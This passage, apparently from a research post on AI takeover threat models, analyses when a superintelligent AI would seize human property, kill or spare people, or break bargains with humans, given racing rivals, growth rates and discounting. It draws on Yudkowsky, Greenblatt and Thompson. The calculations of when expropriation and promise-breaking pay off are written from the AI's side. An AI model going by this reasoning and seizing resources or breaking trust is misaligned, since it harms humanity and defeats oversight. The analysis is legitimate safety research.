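All four have to be true of the same race at the same time. A race with aliens may already be under way, but a few days hardly matter in it. They could matter a great deal in a close race between two AIs, but nobody knows whether such a race will happen or how long it would stay close.

### Growth and rivalry

Whether AIs from Earth race each other to colonize space depends on how many become superintelligent at about the same time and whether they can agree to divide what they find. A single superintelligence that can stop anyone from building another would be racing only against aliens, which nobody has detected.

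Even without a rival, a fast-growing superintelligence would rather have resources now than later. Suppose it doubles its holdings every year. It can seize human property equal to 1% of today's holdings, or leave the property alone and receive useful goods equal to 0.5% of today's holdings every year. A unit it holds today will be two units next year, so its effective discount rate is at least 100% a year. At a 100% rate, the whole stream of goods is worth only 0.5% of today's holdings, half as much as the property it could seize.

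But this choice makes little difference to the AI. The extra 0.5% brings its plans forward by less than three days. If it is racing only against the expansion of space, that increases what it eventually gets by about one part in a trillion. Fast growth is enough to make an AI that cares nothing for humans prefer seizure, but the preference is strong only if the AI has a close rival.

### How much humans hold

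Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, as Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Earth also has about three millionths of the solar system's mass. Most of the rest is in the Sun, where it is hard to mine, so the other planets are a better comparison. Earth makes up about 1/450 of the mass of all the planets and about half the mass of the four rocky ones.

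However, a builder of probes doesn't need Earth's rock. *Eternity in six hours* describes solar collectors made from material mined on Mercury, which has an eighteenth of Earth's mass. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about a seventh as much energy as lifting it off Earth.

In *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, one reader compares Earth's share of planetary mass to the share of Earth's land in national parks. Another replies that weighting land by economic productivity changes the comparison. It changes enormously at the start of colonization, because Earth has nearly all of the solar system's factories, mines and power stations.

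The share of resources that humans hold therefore falls from almost all to almost none as an AI builds in space. Suppose the AI's industry starts equal to humanity's and doubles every year, while humanity's stays constant. The table shows how much lead time the AI would gain by seizing all human industry. The last column shows how much this would raise its chance of beating an equal rival, using the odds from the previous section with six months as the scale of luck.

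| Years of doubling | Human industry as a share of the AI's | Lead time from seizing all of it | Gain against an equal rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 year | 38 percentage points |
| 3 | 12.5% | 62 days | 8 points |
| 7 | 0.8% | 4 days | 0.6 points |
| 10 | 0.1% | 12 hours | 0.07 points |
| 20 | 1 millionth | 43 seconds | 0.00007 points |
| 30 | 1 billionth | 0.04 seconds | Less than 0.0000001 points |

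The Sun could support this growth. An AI that starts with the roughly 20 trillion watts humanity uses today can double its energy use about 44 times before it needs more than the Sun gives out. The temptation to seize human industry is therefore greatest at the start and mostly gone after ten years. If the AI's industry grew only as fast as the world economy does now, about 3% a year, the same decline would take about 230 years.

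The share of an AI's resources needed to keep people alive falls in the same way. Yudkowsky estimates that eight billion human bodies, at 100 watts each, run on 800 billion watts. That is about 4% of the energy humanity uses today, but only two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. Growing people's food takes much more. An AI with industry in space could take everything people own and still keep them alive with a very small share of its resources.

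### Why early seizure may not buy much speed

The table leaves out what an AI could lose by seizing property early. While people still operate much of the industry, an AI that takes a factory may lose the workers who keep it running. People may also be able to resist. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects an AI takeover to cause either relatively few deaths or extinction. He thinks explosive industrial growth is unlikely to kill people while they stand by, because they would fight back. If a fight delayed the AI's growth by a week, the AI would lose more time than it gained by seizing property worth 1% of its own.

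The AI may also be able to get most of the speed by leasing industry instead of seizing it. Suppose it leases industry worth 1% of its own and pays the owners a tenth of what that industry earns. The AI keeps the other nine tenths from the first day, so seizing the industry would save it only about another half a day.

The AI could also borrow resources from humans. An AI that doubles its resources every year could turn one borrowed unit into about 1,000 in ten years, while a human lender who normally earns 5% a year would be content to get back 1.6 units. The more hurried the AI is, the more both sides can gain from such a loan. But the lender has to trust the AI to repay after it has won the race, when it may no longer need anything from humans.

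### What a 1% gain is worth

To compare different races, suppose that human property amounts to 1% of what the AI already holds. If the AI's holdings double every year, seizing that property puts it about five days ahead. In a race against aliens, the benefit of seizure is this lead, measured in years, multiplied by the share of everything obtainable that the AI would lose by starting a year later. In a race against another AI, the benefit is the improvement in its odds of winning.

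The last column of the table shows the largest risk of losing everything, for example in a failed attack, that the AI would accept for this benefit if it cared only about how much it eventually gets.

| Situation | What 1% more resources adds | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| No rivals, only the expansion of space | 2.6 parts in a trillion | 1 in 380 billion |
| Aliens on all sides after 1 billion years | 2 parts in 100 billion | 1 in 46 billion |
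| Aliens on all sides after 200 million years | 1 part in 10 billion | 1 in 9 billion |
| A rival AI two years behind | 0.05 percentage points | 1 in 1,900 |
| A tied rival AI | 0.7 percentage points | 1 in 70 |
| A colony at Hanson's frontier | 1% | 1 in 100 |

If the AI is racing only aliens, almost any drawback makes seizing human property a mistake. Suppose seizure has a one-in-a-billion chance of starting a war that destroys the AI. If the AI would otherwise meet aliens after a billion years, its expected loss is about 46 times its expected gain. In a tied race with another AI, it would accept a more than 1% risk of such a war.

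An AI with no rivals has the least reason to hurry, but it may also have the least reason to keep its word, because there are no other AIs whose trust it could lose.

A colony at Hanson's frontier has a strong use for extra resources, since 1% more lets it send out 1% more seeds. At a growth rate of 10% a year, that gain equals about 36 days of growth, and each year of delay loses the colony about 10% of its value. But the colony is too far from Earth to use anything there. It would threaten people only if they lived near the frontier or if their bargain reserved some of the stars there for them. A lineage that passes over every hundredth star because it belongs to humans may fall behind one that doesn't. A promise of stars at the frontier could therefore be harder to keep than a promise to leave Earth alone.

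Even an AI that is in no hurry has a reason to break a promise of future stars. If it has promised humans 1% of all the galaxies it reaches, it gains about 1% by breaking that promise, whether or not it has rivals. That gain is over 400 million times the value of saving five days in a race against aliens a billion years away.

### The cost of being the only one to hold back

In a tied race, an AI loses the 0.7 points if it leaves human property alone while its rival takes an equal amount from somewhere else. If both AIs hold back, neither falls behind, and each loses only about as much as it would from a five-day delay in a race against aliens. Two AIs that could trust each other would therefore give up almost nothing by agreeing to spare humans. They might also find the agreement fairly easy to check, because a city or a power station is harder to hide than a launch site.

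Without an agreement, two competing AIs are in the same position as skippers in an unregulated fishery. Each can gain an advantage by seizing human property if the other holds back, and can avoid falling behind by seizing it if the other does too.

People could also give AIs a reason for restraint by lending their property to whichever AI treats them better. In a tied race, an AI that borrows the 1% gains nearly the same 0.7 points as one that steals it, so the race raises the value of bargaining as well as stealing. But this works only if people can protect their property from one AI long enough to lend it to another.

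### Whether an AI would spare humanity because it is cheap

In a race against distant aliens, sparing humanity would take so little of an AI's resources that even a weak motive might be enough. Yudkowsky objects to the stronger claim that superintelligences would leave Earth alone simply because the solar system is so large. In the MIRI essay, he calculates that leaving a gap in a Dyson swarm for Earth's sunlight would take 4.5 ten-billionths of an AI's income. The same share of businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Yudkowsky says Arnault would send you that only if he wanted to, not just because he can afford it.

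Some LessWrong commenters find the analogy unfair. One points out that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, so someone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Another says that humans would be asking to keep something they already have, which is more like Arnault taking over your $77-a-year company, making it hugely profitable, and then deciding whether to pay you a $77 pension. These replies make a small motive to give seem more likely, but they still rely on Arnault having one, so they don't contradict Yudkowsky's narrow point.

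Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that comparative advantage would always let humans pay for their sunlight. Under that principle, two parties can gain by trading if each keeps its land and labour, but the stronger party may gain more by taking the other's land. Suppose a person's work is worth 3 a year to an AI, and the land and sunlight that support the person would yield 5 a year if the AI took them. Trading with the person is better for the AI than leaving them alone, but taking the land is better still. Horses were in a similar position when cars arrived, because their work was no longer always worth the cost of their hay.

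Sunlight is probably a very small part of what the AI would give up by sparing humanity. In the six-hour launch described in *Eternity in six hours*, leaving a gap for Earth in the swarm of solar collectors would lengthen the launch by about ten millionths of a second. But the gap might not be enough to protect Earth because, as one of the LessWrong readers notes, the planet would also receive waste heat from the swarm. If the swarm were inside Earth's orbit, this could double the energy reaching Earth and warm it by around 50 degrees Celsius, unless the AI directed the heat elsewhere.

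Ryan Greenblatt expects delay to be an AI's main loss from keeping people alive. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, he estimates that doing so would probably slow the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources AIs could eventually reach. The delay-cost formula gives a similar answer for a one-month delay, about 0.1 billionths if the AI meets aliens after a billion years and 0.6 billionths if it meets them after 200 million. A year's delay would lose the AI more than a billionth in either case, which is still very little.

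The ways of sparing people that use the fewest resources could leave them with almost nothing. Greenblatt thinks an AI with only a slight motive to spare them might destroy the biosphere and keep people in shelters, or copy their minds into computers, which might take a trillionth of its resources or less. These people would survive, but the AI would still have expropriated them.

He thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. It might care about them slightly, or expect a reward from someone else who does, such as aliens it meets later. He also sees a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. The AI might be so impatient that it would lose much more than a millionth of what it values by waiting a month, or it might be in an industrial race with other AIs and unable to coordinate with them. It might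 also never get around to such a minor goal.

Greenblatt notes that most kinds of impatience would make a takeover less attractive. For example, an AI that discounts at 30% a year would value a prize five years away at 27% of its full worth.

Overall, he guesses, in what he calls "pretty low-effort notes", that a takeover would kill about half of all people and has a 25% chance of causing extinction. He treats impatience and races between AIs as exceptions, but in these cases even a short delay can mean a large loss.

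### A small share or a large number of stars

An AI without rivals loses about three galaxies for each year it waits. That is a tiny share of the reachable universe, but even a month's delay loses about a quarter of a galaxy, or 25 billion stars if a galaxy has 100 billion. Whether the AI would accept this loss depends on how it values people.

A superintelligence might be willing to use a billionth of its resources, however large they are, to keep humanity alive, in which case it would accept a month's delay. Or it might value humanity at a fixed number of stars. One reader of Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that loses 1 point for every person it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it uses, so eight billion people are worth eight million stars to it. This AI would give up the solar system to save them, but it would let them all die to avoid a month's delay. To accept the delay,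 it would have to value each person at more than three stars.

If the same AI met aliens after a billion years and they limited it to ten million galaxies, it would lose only about 125 million stars by delaying a month. That is a larger share of what it could get than it would lose in an empty universe, but far fewer stars, because it could get fewer in total. An AI that values people at a fixed number of stars might therefore find it easier to spare them if aliens were nearby.

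The reader who proposed these numbers thinks there is at most a 10–15% chance that an AI would care about people even slightly. Yudkowsky thinks developers don't know how to give a superintelligence such a motive, though he does not argue the point here.

Other small reasons could affect whether the AI spares humanity. One reader in the LessWrong discussion suggests that an AI might suspect it is in a simulation testing whether it spares its creators. It might well put the probability of this above one in two billion. But small motives could also favour harming people. Another reader asks why an AI with a one-in-a-trillion concern for weaker beings couldn't have a one-in-a-trillion wish to watch its enemies suffer. In a tied race, motives this small would not change the AI's decision, since they would have to outweigh 0.7 percentage points.

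Yudkowsky and his readers also disagree about how relentlessly an AI would pursue resources. He expects at least one superintelligence to want all the sunlight, because companies will replace an AI that does little with one that does more, and even a lazy AI might build a tireless one to work for it. He compares this to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn. One reader offers a counterexample, HexHex, which plays the board game Hex. Its developers rewarded it only for winning and had trouble training it to finish won games quickly. This is weak evidence about superintelligence, but it suggests that an AI needn't hurry if it is sure of getting what it wants, which it wouldn't be if it had a close rival.

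### Thompson's case for restraint

Thompson argues that an AI could have reason to restrain itself even if it gave human welfare no weight. In his model, the AI wants zinc, which humans produce. In the simplest version, a human government can still punish theft, and does so if it is better off punishing the theft than ignoring it. The AI then buys its zinc, because stealing it and being punished would leave the AI worse off.

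He next supposes that the AI is too strong to punish, but that equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas. The AI can take anything from the humans in its own area but nothing from the other AIs. If it steals everything, people move part of their production to a rival that takes less.

This leads to the condition from the first section. With $S$ for the first year's theft, $s$ for each later year's, $T$ for a year of moderate taking (which Thompson calls skimming) and $\delta$ for the weight on next year's payoff, the AI does at least as well by skimming when

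$$\frac{T}{1-\delta} \ge S + \frac{\delta s}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \delta(S-s) \ge S-T.$$

For example, if $S = 100$, $T = 30$ and $s = 5$, the AI skims when $\delta$ is at least 0.74, or equivalently when its effective discount rate is about 36% a year or less.

A lone ruler taxes people instead of skimming, but it faces the same condition even though they have nowhere else to go. A ruler benefits when people prosper if it has a lasting hold on their output. It might even limit its own power, for instance by committing to a fixed tax rate, if this encouraged people to produce enough extra zinc.

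In this model, patience limits how much the AI takes but doesn't stop it from taking. Thompson assumes that $S > T > s > E$, where $E$ is what the AI would earn by trading honestly, so honest trade is its worst option once nobody can punish it. A patient AI takes part of people's output forever, while an impatient one takes everything at once. Thompson accepts that the same logic applies to slavery, where a patient owner feeds and educates people because this makes them more productive. A race could lead the AI to take everything instead of a part, but removing the race wouldn't secure anyone's property.

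### How a race changes Thompson's condition

A rival AI nearby makes restraint more attractive because people can leave for it, but aliens a billion light-years away are too distant to offer that protection. In the example, suppose the ability to leave lowers $s$ from 20 to 5. The highest discount rate at which the AI does better by skimming then rises from 14% to 36%.

But an AI in a race may also be growing very fast. If it doubles its resources every year, it gives next year's payoff a weight of at most 0.5. To be worth choosing, skimming would then have to yield at least 52.5 a year, more than half of what the AI could steal at once.

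The rival may not take less, either. Thompson suggests it might take less because it needs little zinc or is more benevolent. But two AIs racing for the same stars would both want all the material they could get, although each might treat people well for a while to draw them away from the other.

His remedy for an AI that gets only one chance to steal has a similar weakness. People produce only enough to live on unless the AI pays them in advance. The AI will pay if the weight it gives to later delivery is at least $I/E$, where $I$ is what it would get by ignoring them and $E$ is what it would get by trading with them. If $I = 60$ and $E = 80$, the weight must be at least 0.75. An AI that doubles its resources every year gives a weight of only 0.5 to goods delivered a year later, so it would rather ignore them. A loan would suit it better because it would get the goods first, but people would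 then have to trust it to pay.

### People who produce nothing and cannot leave

Thompson concludes that an AI would confiscate everything only if humans could neither punish it nor leave, and the AI was also impatient. This is reassuring if a superintelligence is as patient as he expects, but the conclusion depends on people producing something the AI wants.

Suppose machines do all the work and people only own them. The machines yield 10 a year, whoever owns them. An AI can tax away 3 of this every year, or seize the machines and receive all 10. Seizure gives it more every year, because the machines keep working after their owners have lost them. In Thompson's notation, $s$ is now larger than $T$, so the condition fails for every $\delta$ below 1.

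It also fails if people produce nothing and the AI can use their land and materials only once. Both $T$ and $s$ are then zero, so the condition becomes $\delta S \ge S$. No AI that discounts the future at all can satisfy this, and one that doesn't discount would still gain by taking $S$.

The chance to leave gives these people little protection, because they can't take ore, land or sunlight with them and a rival AI has no material reason to welcome people who bring nothing. Leaving protects workers better, because the old ruler loses their useful skills and the new one gains them.

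Thompson briefly considers an AI that doesn't rely on humans for anything. He says it would have little reason to steal, though its pollution might harm people, and they might be able to pay it to stop. But an AI that doesn't need human labour can still want more matter and energy. If it were building probes, for example, it might want the zinc under people's homes even if it didn't need human miners.

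He also argues that humans would keep a comparative advantage in simple work, because a superintelligence has better uses for its computing power. Even if he is right, their work has to be worth more to the AI than the resources that keep them alive and working. Yudkowsky makes this objection using the example of horses, and Thompson's model doesn't account for it.

### Too hurried, or nothing to gain

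An AI might break a bargain because competition with rivals makes it too impatient to wait for the benefits, or because the bargain offers it no benefits. We can tell these apart by asking what the AI would do if it had no rivals. It would keep the bargain if impatience were the only problem, but it would still have no reason to do so if it gained nothing from the bargain.

If the AI would break its bargain because it is in a hurry, people can try to slow the race or get the AI what it needs sooner. Rivals might agree to leave human property alone, or let one another inspect their launch sites so that the leader has less to fear. People could lease or lend the AI what they have. None of this helps if the bargain is worth nothing to the AI. The AI would then keep it only if it cared about people for their own sake, or depended on other AIs that would stop trusting it if it robbed people.

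The same bargain may face both problems at different times. At first, human labour and industry are useful, but a close rival may make the AI too impatient to wait for what they produce. Later, the AI may be very patient, but people may have nothing left to offer it. If their help is worth 1 a year for ten years and nothing afterwards, the bargain is worth at most 10, even to a perfectly patient AI, so it can't outweigh an immediate gain of 20 from breaking it. But if the AI waits ten years while its industry, initially the same size as humanity's, doubles every year, seizing all human industry would then save it only about 12 hours of growth. A very small reason to leave people alone might be enough at that point, unless the AI is still in a close race.
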